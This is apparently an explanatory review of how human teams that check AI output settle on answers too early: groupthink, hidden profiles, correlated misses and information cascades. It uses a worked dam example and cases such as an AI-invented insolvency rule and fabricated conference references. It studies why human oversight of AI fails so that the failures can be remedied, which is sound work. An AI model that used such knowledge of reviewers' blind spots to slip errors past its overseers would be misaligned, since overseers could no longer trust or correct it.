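# Collaborative sensemaking and groupthink in teams that oversee AI output

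## What it means for a team to check AI output

In collaborative sensemaking, people work together to gather evidence about something unclear and try explanations until one fits the evidence well enough to act on. Organisations now use it to oversee artificial intelligence (AI). When an AI system's output is too long or too technical for one person to check, they assign several people to it and give them shared displays, notes and chat. A team has more people to examine the output and more kinds of knowledge than a lone reviewer. But it may settle on one answer before it has weighed the alternatives or used the evidence its members hold. This is called premature convergence. Groupthink, as the psychologist Irving Janis used the word, is the form of premature convergence that comes from a close-knit group's wish to agree.

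One person or a team can oversee AI output. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) allows for either, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl, includes the choice among the decisions an organisation has to make.

### One error, two outcomes

Suppose a water authority wants to raise the level of a reservoir and has an AI system write a 200-page analysis of the risks. In the flood chapter, the system misreads river flows given in cubic metres per second as cubic feet per second, which makes every flood about 35 times too small. The analysis therefore concludes that the spillway, the channel that carries excess water past the dam, will fill only once in ten thousand years. A hydrologist, a dam engineer and a planner open the document on a shared screen to review it. Each can see the others' highlights and comments, and which pages they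 have opened.

One afternoon the hydrologist reaches the table of flows, thinks a river this size cannot run so low in flood, and highlights the column. When the other two see the highlight appear, the engineer leaves the chapter on concrete and opens the original gauge records, and the planner holds back the approval.

On another afternoon the engineer gets to the flood chapter first, skims it and writes "flows fine" in the margin. The hydrologist has a vague doubt about the table but sees the note and moves on to the next chapter. The planner counts two experts as having passed the flood figures and approves them. The screen has spread the engineer's approval to the others, as it would have spread an error one of them had found.

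In spring 2026, a junior lawyer at the law firm Pinsent Masons asked an AI about a point of insolvency law, and it generated false text that purported to be Insolvency Rule 12.37(5), according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026). The text went into a letter to the court. A solicitor and a partner of 14 years' standing both checked the draft and confirmed within about two hours that it was fine, the Law Gazette reported. The judge had never heard of the rule and immediately suspected that an AI had invented it. The firm then sent a letter of explanation, which the junior had also drafted with AI and which was also wrong. Both letters led to the hearing and to Mullen's (2026) judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*. The lawyers passed the draft up a line of seniority and had no shared workspace, so the case is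 relevant to review by several people but doesn't show what effect shared displays have.

### Two loops and a shared screen

In 2005 Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card described how intelligence analysts get from a mass of documents to a finding. Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, divides the work into two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst looks for information, filters it, and reads and extracts what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds a mental model of the situation and revises it to fit the evidence as well as possible. The analyst moves back and forth between the loops, because a new fact may change the explanation and a new explanation has to be checked against more facts. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026) applies the model to long discussions among Wikipedia editors and lists the stages as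 search and filter, read and extract, schematize (arrange the extracts in a pattern), build a case, and tell the story.

The hydrologist is foraging when she opens the gauge records. She turns to sensemaking when she asks whether a dry catchment, another dam upstream or a wrong unit could explain such small floods. A gauge record that contradicts the table is an example of what Rojo calls "residue" in *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, a set of lecture slides on the 2005 paper. Residue is any item that fits no current explanation and so prompts a search for a better one.

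Pirolli and Card's analysts went through both loops themselves, but a reviewer of AI output starts with a finished account. Guan and Rieh (2026), in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, argue that a ready-made synthesis reduces the work to judging whether the output is plausible, and that users may lose sight of how the system chose its sources, weighed them and handled conflicts between them. Judging plausibility is a poor way to find the dam error, because small floods look ordinary on the page. Lawyers have the same problem, as a speaker named Howorth pointed out in the Law Gazette (2026). An invented rule fails as soon as somebody looks it up, but a real clause that is wrong for the matter in hand looks like correct work. To find that kind of error, reviewers have to reopen the loops by going back to the evidence and trying another explanation.

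A shared workspace helps a team check AI output together. Members work from the same evidence, rather than a private copy or a colleague's summary, and can read each other's notes. They can also see what their teammates have looked at, and therefore what nobody has. Pirolli's team built a shared workspace called CACHE for intelligence analysts. Each analyst fills in a table with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each hypothesis, and marks in each cell how well the two agree. Analysts can read their teammates' tables and talk in a chat window, which has a ticker that reports when a teammate has added a piece of evidence or rated a shared piece differently.

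Cheng and Houben (2026) argue in *Who's Sense is This?* that people who see someone else's insight while their own understanding is still vague may settle on that view without checking it, and that an AI will usually be the one to offer its insight too soon. They did not test this argument, but it fits the example of the engineer's margin note. Guan and Rieh propose a workspace that records who contributed what and on which evidence, and that keeps competing interpretations side by side until people decide between them. They have not tested it on teams.

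### Four causes of one silence

The hydrologist's silence on the second afternoon could have had at least four different causes, though people often call every failure of this kind groupthink. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for the others.

She may still believe the table is wrong but say nothing, because she does not want to contradict a respected colleague in front of the planner. If this wish to agree is what keeps her silent, asking each reviewer for a private verdict before the discussion would reveal her objection.

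Or she may have changed her mind through anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one has seen, whether it came from the engineer or the AI. Asking for her verdict in private wouldn't help, because she would now honestly write "fine". The remedy is for her to record her own judgment before she sees anyone else's. A hydrologist can't write her own 200-page analysis first, but she can note the worst flood she would expect before she looks at the table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, lists "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before they accept advice, among the measures that helped.

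Perhaps she didn't look hard because two other people were also checking. Psychologists call this social loafing, and the obvious remedy is to make one named person answerable for each chapter. But what looks like loafing may have another cause. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Two of the references contained obvious leftover text, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname". Ansari concludes that reviewers don't normally check references as part of their job, so the failure may have little to do with effort. Showing that they loafed would require evidence that the same reviewers check more when they work alone, which Ansari did not have. Ansari's remedy is to check references automatically when authors submit.

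The last cause is that members fail to pool what they know. Suppose the engineer remembers that the spillway ran almost full in 1996 but thinks that flood was a freak event. The hydrologist knows that the river reaches its 1996 level about once every ten years but has never heard about the spillway. The two facts contradict the analysis only when someone combines them. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, and it can arise even when nobody is timid, lazy or anchored on an earlier answer. At Pinsent Masons, the junior knew that the AI had written the text and had seen its statement that it was not "fully confident" of its reading of the law. The solicitor knew only that the junior sometimes used AI, and the partner did not know that the junior used it at all.

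Pirolli's survey of earlier experiments finds that groups who meet face to face focus on information their members have in common. The remedies it lists are giving members expert roles, keeping written records, presenting the task as a problem to solve rather than a matter of opinion, and having people rank the options instead of picking one. A shared workspace should help most with this focus on common information, provided that members put their own facts into it.

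Anyone who sees only the final approval cannot tell the four apart. Members' private answers, recorded before the discussion, would distinguish the wish to agree from anchoring, and a log of who opened which page would give some evidence of loafing.

### Yardsticks

The simplest measure, errors caught, is the share of errors in the output that the team flags before approving it. A team that flags everything would score perfectly, so two more measures are needed. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the team accepts. Under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that the team rejects.

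Suppose the dam analysis contains 100 claims, ten of them wrong. A team that accepts four of the ten wrong claims and rejects nine of the 90 sound ones has an over-reliance rate of 40% and an under-reliance rate of 10%. It reaches the right verdict on 87 claims. A team that approves all 100 without reading them reaches the right verdict on 90, so it has the higher overall accuracy even though it caught no errors. Even so, 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used accuracy as a measure.

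Published reliance rates need careful reading because researchers divide by different totals. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer and gives it up for the AI's wrong one. On this view, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses a similar count for human teams that answered questions with AI help. Wrong advice misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases in which they had been right at first, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. The first figure rose above 10% when the AIs agreed with one another on a wrong answer. A rate calculated over all the cases in which the AI was wrong would be different, because it would include questions the teams would have got wrong unaided.

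Another measure compares a team's confidence with its accuracy. Agreement can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and those who rely on the team's approval usually have only its confidence to judge by.

The fair baseline for a team is a nominal group, which is the same number of people, with the same material and time, who work separately and whose findings somebody pools afterwards. Comparing the team with one reviewer overstates the benefit of working together, because three people have three chances to notice an error even if they never speak. If each finds the flow error four times in ten, and their misses are independent, at least one of the three will find it nearly eight times in ten. An interacting group, whose members discuss or share their work before they answer, might find it six times in ten. It would do better than any one member but still miss errors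 that the members would have caught separately. Pooling findings also pools false alarms, so the comparison has to cover under-reliance as well as errors caught.

Pirolli's test of CACHE shows how much the baseline can change a result. Twenty-seven students, in threes, weighed three explanations of the 1989 gun-turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The experimenters first steered each student towards one explanation, then supplied evidence that supported all three equally, so that an unbiased student would end with about 33% belief in each. Belief in the first explanation rose from 57% to 72% in groups whose members all started from the same one, and fell from 56% to 47% in groups with mixed starting views. Among students who worked alone it fell from 62% to 41%, so the mixed groups did better than the uniform groups but worse than individuals.

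Discussion also did not lead groups to use more of the evidence. The mixed groups used about 64 of the 80 pieces between them, while nominal groups used 65 to 67. Eight of the 18 students in interacting groups complained about lack of time, compared with none of the nine who worked alone. Confidence rose in every condition, including the like-minded groups that were moving away from the balanced answer. The experiment involved no AI and only three groups of each kind. Its statistical tests also treat teammates as independent of one another, so it supports the method of comparison better than any particular figure.

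### Why the question matters in late 2026

AI systems now produce more code, proofs and analysis than any one person can read, and the people who check this output are falling behind. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. That year, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for a 237-page report after an outside academic found it full of fabricated references (Fortune, 2025). AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, add to the work of checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished output does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that people have to supervise an agent while it works.

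The usual safeguard against AI errors is to keep a human in the process. In open-source intelligence, which works from public material, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" component of responsible AI. It lists as an unanswered question when human review catches errors and when it merely approves them.

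### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories and formal models explain why a team might settle on a conclusion too early, and researchers can use them to decide what to look for, but not to determine how often it happens. In studies of working teams, the participants have real expertise and real stakes, but the observers seldom know how many errors everyone missed.

A laboratory experiment solves that problem, because the experimenter plants the errors and can run a nominal group beside the team. But it is less realistic. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same weakness across research on AI oversight, most of which is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

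Design studies can show whether people can use a tool and whether they like it, but liking a tool is weak evidence that it improves judgment. CACHE's users rated it 4.04 out of 5 on average, and even the like-minded groups, whose bias grew, rated it above the midpoint.

Project records can show who caught which errors in real work. The 2026 study *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* traces the errors in three experiments that a person and a team of AI agents ran together. Errors that the person caught in others' work accounted for 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections, and the person often found them by looking at charts that one of the agents had drawn. Such records leave out errors that nobody noticed. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system fail, has a similar limit because nobody has a full list of the faults it should have found.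 In a blind audit, somebody plants a fault in the model without telling the investigators what it is, so their findings can be checked against a known answer. However, one planted fault may not resemble those that arise by accident.

Studies of systems in daily use have the largest samples but the least experimental control. For example, the 100 fabricated references that Ansari reports had all passed peer review. Nobody counted the ones reviewers caught, so the share that peer review catches is unknown.

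## Theories and models of why groups settle too early

The best-known explanation of why groups settle too early came from Irving Janis's study of foreign-policy disasters. He wanted to know how President Kennedy and some of the ablest officials in Washington came to approve the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He read hundreds of documents on that decision and on others, such as the US Navy's failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. In *Groupthink*, first published in 1971, Janis blamed the way the groups worked rather than the stupidity of their members.

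### Janis's theory

Janis expected groupthink where people work closely together, share values and face a crisis that puts them all under stress. They help one another stay confident and calm, and criticism threatens both. He thought the danger was greater in friendlier groups, but he did not think every close-knit group would fall into groupthink. He wrote that a group with defined roles and a habit of critical inquiry could probably make better decisions than any of its members alone.

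Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, assume their group is morally right, explain away warnings, and stereotype their opponents as evil, weak or stupid. Kennedy's advisers, for example, never questioned the CIA's assumption that obsolete bombers could destroy Cuba's air force. The other four symptoms keep up an appearance of agreement. Members put pressure on anyone who voices a doubt, keep quiet about their own doubts, and take silence for assent, so that the group looks unanimous. Some also act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader and their colleagues.

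The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who advised Kennedy, faced several of these pressures. He had objected to the invasion in a memorandum but said little in the meetings. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked the members for their votes but did not call on him. The president's brother Robert took him aside at a party and told him not to push the matter further. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, failed to pass on the objections of three officials outside the group.

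Janis predicted that a group with the symptoms of groupthink would show six faults in its deliberations. The group considers only a few courses of action, often two. It does not re-examine its first choice when it learns of new risks, and it spends little time on whether the options it rejected could be made to work. It seeks little expert advice, focuses mainly on facts that support its choice, and makes no plans for what might go wrong. A team that reviews an AI system's analysis could show all six faults, with the AI's recommendation as its first choice.

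Janis thought that people in a close-knit group are less afraid to speak, and that groupthink occurs because they come to believe what the group believes, not because fear keeps them quiet. Schlesinger's case fits this poorly, since he continued to think the Bay of Pigs invasion was a mistake. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research (Esser, 1998), reports that Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and found that members went along in public without being persuaded in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions. In four other decisions, including the one before Pearl Harbor, they had come to accept the group's view. A private ballot would therefore have revealed dissent over the Bay of Pigs, but the naval staff in Hawaii would probably still have voted that they were safe.

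Janis drew his remedies from two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's missile-crisis group had almost the same members as the Bay of Pigs group, but he had changed how it worked. Janis recommended that leaders hold back their own preferences at the start and ask every member to act as a critic. He also advised organisations to set several groups to work on the same question under different leaders. Each group should bring in outside experts, split into subgroups from time to time, and appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. Before the final decision, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting for any remaining doubts. He admitted that these measures could cause delay, hurt feelings and leaks. His comparison also raises a problem for his theory. If almost the same people decided badly in 1961 and well in 1962, procedure seems to explain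 the difference better than the group's closeness does.

### What the tests found

Researchers who checked the historical records mostly found the pattern Janis had described. In the most thorough study, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared historians' accounts of ten decisions with an ideal profile of groupthink. Their results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his original cases, five as groupthink and two as careful deliberation. Another team coded 88 statements from the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as evidence for or against groupthink. Statements for it were twice as common as statements against it, and their share rose during the 24 hours before the launch.

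This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the cases drew attention because they ended badly. A researcher who knows that a decision failed can easily see suppressed doubt in the minutes. The same studies also cast doubt on cohesion as the cause. Tetlock's team found that the search for agreement was only weakly linked to cohesion but strongly linked to faults in organisation and procedure. All eight decisions that McCauley examined came from cohesive groups, yet he classed only six as groupthink. The jury in the drug trial of the car maker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions but showed none of the symptoms. Researchers who studied the jury credited its methodical procedure.

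Experiments can separate these causes. In a 1977 experiment, Flowers asked groups of friends and groups of strangers to decide what a school should do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Each member had some facts that the others lacked. Flowers trained some leaders to direct the discussion and others to leave it open. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, while friendship made no difference.

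Esser counted eleven laboratory studies of groupthink. They gave little or no support to the idea that cohesion causes it, and some results pointed to the opposite. In a 1985 experiment by Leana, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more. A meta-analysis of nine studies found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, but it did not rule out that cohesion may do harm in large groups when it is based on personal liking. The evidence on leaders was more consistent. In Leana's experiment, groups whose leader announced a preferred solution early tended to adopt it, although members agreed with it less in private. In a 1991 study by Kroon and colleagues, members who expected to be held accountable for the decision found it harder to reach agreement and took fewer risks.

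Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years. Few of the experiments produced the bad decisions that are supposed to be its hallmark, and none confirmed the whole chain from causes through symptoms to faults in decision-making. Some of the positive results were also close to trivial, because groups told to limit their discussion did limit it.

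One defence of Janis is that laboratory experiments cannot reproduce his main cause, because students who have just been falsely told that their personalities match are not much like a president's inner circle. The theory is also too large to test all at once. Rose (2011) reports in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that only a few of its 24 variables have been adequately tested. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms occur in a far wider range of groups than Janis expected, and so do not depend on the special conditions Janis described. Aldag, a critic of the theory since the 1990s, complains in *Groupthink* (2022) that textbooks still present it as established fact.

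Friendliness in a team that checks AI output is therefore weak evidence that the team will settle too early. The experiments give more reason to worry about a lead reviewer who announces a verdict at the start, or a procedure with no step that requires anyone to consider an alternative.

### Facts that only one member holds

A hidden profile can mislead a team even when its members feel no pressure to agree. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the tasks experimenters use, the facts everyone knows point to one option, while facts members hold separately point to a better one.

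Suppose the AI's analysis of the dam recommends raising the reservoir this year, and the three reviewers can either accept this or insist on repairing the spillway first. All three have read the analysis, which gives three facts in favour of raising the reservoir. Each reviewer also knows two facts in favour of repair from their own work, and no two reviewers know the same ones. If all the facts carry equal weight, each reviewer prefers raising the reservoir, because they know three facts for it and only two for repair, even though the group together knows six for repair.

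Discussion is unlikely to correct this, because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up than facts that only one person knows. Suppose each of the three reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all three know has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. On average, each reviewer hears about one of the four facts they lacked, which leaves them with roughly three reasons on each side. They have also heard their colleagues repeat the reasons for raising, and may have said at the start that they preferred raising.

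Zercher and colleagues describe a model by Brodbeck and others (2007) in which three habits lead to such failures. Teams trade opinions instead of facts, they spend their discussion on what everybody already knows, and individuals trust information more when somebody else can confirm it, which is impossible when only one member has it.

Garold Stasser and William Titus first demonstrated the effect in 1985, with groups of students who had to choose a student body president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the strongest candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, an arrangement called a hidden profile, most groups chose somebody else. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer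 than groups whose members had all the facts. Groups mentioned more of the facts they shared than of those only one member held, by two standard deviations. Those that discussed more of the facts held by only one member made better decisions. It made no difference whether members met in person or communicated by computer, so there is little reason to expect a chat window alone to solve the problem.

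Experimenters design these tasks so that the shared facts mislead, and nobody knows how often reviewers of real AI output face this problem. An AI summary may make it more likely, because the whole team then knows everything in the summary, while the reviewers' own knowledge of the river, the concrete or the site stays divided among them.

### Real and assigned disagreement

Group members who start with different opinions have a reason to bring up different facts. In 2000, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested this by asking people for a provisional choice on a business problem, putting them in groups, and letting each group select further articles to read. Groups whose members had all made the same choice picked mostly articles that supported it. Groups with mixed opinions made less one-sided selections. Pirolli's small CACHE experiment had results in the same direction.

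If the members happen to agree, a manager can ask one of them to play devil's advocate, as Janis advised. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with real disagreement in experiments they published in 2001. A person who truly held the minority view led others to produce more and better solutions than one who was known to be playing a part. With a devil's advocate, people tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. One likely reason is that nobody has to wonder whether role-players believe what they argue. (Some researchers have since given the part to an AI.)

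These experiments measured the range of ideas people considered or what they chose to read, not how many errors they caught in a document. A sincere dissenter can also be wrong. Even so, the results suggest a precaution that takes little effort. When two reviewers' private first verdicts differ, an organisation can have those two examine the disputed claim together.

### How much a second checker adds

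Disagreement is useful partly because people who think differently tend to miss different errors. A little arithmetic shows how much this is worth. Suppose that each of two checkers misses an error with probability *q*, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses. When *r* is 0, one checker's misses have no bearing on the other's. When it is 1, they miss exactly the same errors. The probability that both miss an error is

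*q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)

The term *q*² is the chance that two unrelated checkers both miss an error. The rest is the covariance of the two checkers' misses, which equals their correlation multiplied by the variance of a single checker's misses, *q*(1 − *q*). The table shows the share of errors a pair catches when each checker misses 40% and so would catch 60% alone.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | The pair catches | Of the errors one checker missed, the other catches |
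|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 9% | 91% | 78% |
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the second checker's contribution, from 24 percentage points to 12. The correlation can be negative when people have different expertise, for example when the hydrologist tends to catch the very errors that the engineer overlooks. Such a pair does better than a pair with zero correlation.

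Reviewers who never speak to each other can still have correlated misses, because some errors are harder to see than others. An explanation supplied by the AI may raise the correlation further by drawing reviewers' attention to the same places and giving them the same reason to accept a claim. Suppose that without an explanation, each reviewer has a 40% chance of missing any given error. The explanation makes half of the errors easier to spot, and each reviewer misses only 10% of those. It makes the other half look reasonable, and each reviewer misses 70% of those. The average reviewer still misses 40% overall, so testing reviewers individually would show no difference. But two reviewers together now catch 75% of the errors instead of 84%, and three catch 83% instead of 94%. In the formula, *r* has risen from 0 to about 0.38.

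The figures are invented, but they matter for experimental design. If the members of a nominal group all read the same AI explanation, their misses will be correlated too, and comparing them with a team that talks will not reveal the loss. To measure it, an experimenter also needs reviewers who have not seen the explanation. Social loafing is a separate problem because it raises *q* itself. Experiments have measured social loafing in pairs of people monitoring one automated system.

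### Hutchins's communicating networks

In 1991, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins published a simulation that shows how conversation can produce the correlation that the formula takes as given. He returned to the simulation in his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*.

Each simulated person is a small network of hypotheses. Hypotheses that fit together strengthen one another, and those that conflict weaken one another. For example, a light seen at sea might belong to a large ship that is approaching or a small one that is moving away. "Large" and "approaching" strengthen each other, and both conflict with "small" and "moving away". As the network runs, it settles into one coherent interpretation. After that, evidence for a competing interpretation has little effect, so each simulated person has confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

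The simulation starts with networks that do not communicate. Hutchins explains in *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020) that the interpretation each network reaches depends on how its hypotheses are linked, what evidence it receives, and which way it leans at the start. Networks that differ in any of these may reach different interpretations, so the community explores more than one.

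Hutchins then connects the networks, so that a hypothesis active in one makes the same hypothesis more active in others. The strength of the connection represents how persuasive people are. Each time he restarts the community with more persuasion, the networks move faster towards an interpretation, and they move in groups. Once they reach one, new evidence hardly affects them. He concludes that with rich enough communication, the community would behave like one large mind with a stronger confirmation bias than any individual's.

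A simple model shows how a group can settle too early. Each of three reviewers has a score of +1 if their own evidence favours the AI's claim and −1 if it goes against it. Each reviewer adds the verdicts of the other two, also counted as +1 or −1 and multiplied by a weight *w*, and accepts the claim if the total is above zero. If all three have accepted a claim and each then finds evidence against it, each total becomes −1 + 2*w*. If *w* is 0.4, the total is −0.2, and all three change their minds. If *w* is 0.6, the total is +0.2, and all three go on accepting a claim that each would have rejected working alone. If they had instead looked at the new evidence separately and reached their verdicts before sharing them, each total would have been −1 − 2*w*, and the team would have rejected the claim whatever the weight.

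Hutchins thought that real people "perhaps" communicate richly enough to settle too early in this way. He cites a 1982 study by Robert Buckhout, who asked witnesses of a crime to describe the suspect as a group. Their descriptions were more complete than individual ones but contained significantly more wrong details. Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes better evidence, from an experiment by Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller. They asked 252 people to estimate nine quantities, such as facts about US geography, either alone or in pairs, and then showed them other people's estimates. The pairs were slightly more accurate at first, but they were also more confident and less willing to revise, and by the end their advantage had disappeared. They would have been significantly more accurate if they had given the outside estimates more weight.

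Team members need to form diverse interpretations separately and then bring them together. *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020) considers a community in which one network decides for everybody. If the others cannot report to it, their wider search is wasted, and the group's decision is one individual's. The same happens in a team whose members write private notes that the lead reviewer never reads.

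### Information cascades

Hutchins's simulated people are biased from the start. Economists showed in 1992 that perfectly rational people can also converge on a wrong answer if they act in turn and see one another's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) gives the example of a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three and then announces which colour they think is more common.

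Suppose people take turns privately drawing three marbles from an urn and announcing whether they think it holds mostly red or mostly blue. You are fourth in line, you draw two blues and one red, and all three people before you have said "red". The first person had only their own draw to go on, so they must have seen at least two reds. With your draw, that makes either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so red is already the better guess. The second announcement adds only a little evidence, because that person may have had a draw like yours and reasoned the same way, and the third adds almost nothing. So you say "red", as does everyone after you, and neither your blue marbles nor any drawn later affect the group's answer. This is an information cascade, and it can lead the group to the wrong answer even if most of the marbles its members drew were the right colour.

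How often a group settles on the wrong verdict depends on the quality of its members' private evidence. Suppose reviewers judge a claim one after another, and each sees the earlier verdicts. Each reviewer's own check is right two times out of three, and a reviewer whose check exactly offsets the earlier verdicts goes with the check. Once one verdict leads by two, every later reviewer follows it. Starting from a level count, the next two checks are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9, and if they split, the count is level again. A long line of reviewers therefore settles on the wrong verdict one time in five, and adding reviewers does not reduce that rate. If nine reviewers voted separately, the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time, and with more voters that figure would fall towards zero.

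According to Zollman, groups in the laboratory largely behave as the theory predicts, but individuals depart from it in both directions. Some trust their own private signal when it would be rational to follow the others, which helps those who come after them by adding new information. People also don't realise that the later announcements in a cascade carry almost no information. In one experiment, people sometimes followed the cascade even when their private signal was strong enough to break it.

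The problem arises when people share their conclusions without the evidence behind them. If people showed their marbles instead of announcing a colour, they could count them. Sharing the evidence would also help in a shared document. From the engineer's note, "flows fine", the hydrologist could learn only what the engineer had concluded. If the note had said "skimmed, did not check the gauge records", she would have known how little to rely on that conclusion.

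### When fewer connections help

A group whose members share the evidence itself can still settle too early, because what the group believes affects which evidence it goes on to collect. The philosopher Kevin Zollman made this point in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), with a model adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. He introduces the model with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. The researchers put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. Doctors already know the old treatment's success rate, so work on it reveals nothing about which is better.

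By bad luck, both trials come out slightly against the new treatment. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule, a researcher who learns of both results multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 4/9. The four probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below one half, so nobody tries the new treatment again, and no further evidence can correct the mistake. If the treatment is better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's trial, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56. She would have run another trial and might have discovered the truth.

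Zollman then simulated communities of up to about a dozen researchers in three arrangements, running each 10,000 times. In the first, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only their two neighbours' results. In the second, everyone saw everyone's results. The third was a ring plus one researcher who was in contact with all the rest. The ring was the most likely to settle on the better treatment, and the fully connected community was the least likely. When they did succeed, the fully connected community was much the fastest and the ring was the slowest.

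He also tried every possible network of three to six people, and the pattern held. When only one person in a six-member network was still trying the better treatment, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely to abandon that treatment in the next round as the most reliable sparse one. The total number of connections mattered more than having one very well-connected member, which did not explain the losses.

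In models where people average one another's opinions and get no new evidence, unequal connections are a problem because the group's answer leans towards the first guesses of its best-connected members. Zollman's later overview reports that two experiments with human groups found the same. A lead reviewer whose comments everyone reads may have this kind of influence.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how far Zollman's 2007 result holds by repeating the simulations with other settings. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference so small that misleading results are common. Rosenstock and colleagues varied the better option's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the size of each trial from one case to 6,000, and the size of the community from four members to 100. Sparse networks had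 a notable advantage only in a small part of this range, where the community and the trials were small and the two options were almost equally good. Elsewhere, limiting communication only made learning slower.

Later work has kept the more general idea that a group facing a hard problem benefits when its members try different approaches. In several experiments where people searched together for solutions to difficult problems, limiting the information they shared sometimes improved the group's result. A group can also preserve variety by starting with members who hold strong and differing opinions. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2024) finds in network models that moderate confirmation bias often improves a group's learning, while stronger bias can harm it. Stubborn members keep an unpopular option under consideration long enough for better evidence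 to arrive. This is compatible with Hutchins's result, because in his simulation strong persuasion removes the differences between members that would make their stubbornness useful.

Reviewing AI output resembles Zollman's model in one important way. Once a team has accepted the flood chapter, nobody has a reason to open the gauge records, so the team never sees the evidence that would expose the error. But the AI's figures are wrong by a factor of 35, so a single look at those records would settle the question. This is an easy problem in the sense Rosenstock and colleagues use, so separating the reviewers would gain little. The case for separation is stronger when each piece of evidence is weak, as when reviewers judge whether an AI's forecast rests on sound assumptions.

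### What models can show

Rosenstock and colleagues distinguish two uses for such models. The first is to disprove a claim that something cannot happen, which takes only one example, however artificial. Zollman's simulation, for example, disproves the claim that more communication always makes a group more reliable. The second is to identify something that might happen in real groups and so deserves investigation. For this second use, it matters whether the result holds when the model's settings change and whether the conditions that produce it exist outside the model.

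How often a mechanism operates in working teams depends on quantities that need to be measured, such as the correlation between reviewers' misses, the weight they give a colleague's verdict, and how often they stop looking once somebody else has approved a page. Zollman notes that many of the field's predictions about whole groups remain untested, and that modellers have to use their best guess where measurements are missing.

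## Situation awareness and distributed cognition in working teams

Edwin Hutchins, who built the simulation of communicating networks, also spent years watching real crews. This work began almost by chance in November 1980, when he boarded a US Navy ship to study the men who ran its steam plant and spent most of a day on the navigation bridge, as he recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995). His work there and in airliners led to the view called distributed cognition, which holds that people, tools and displays together do the remembering and reasoning that a task requires. An observer can follow much of a crew's reasoning through its dials, charts and speech, even though they can't see a pilot's thoughts.

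### Setting the landing speeds

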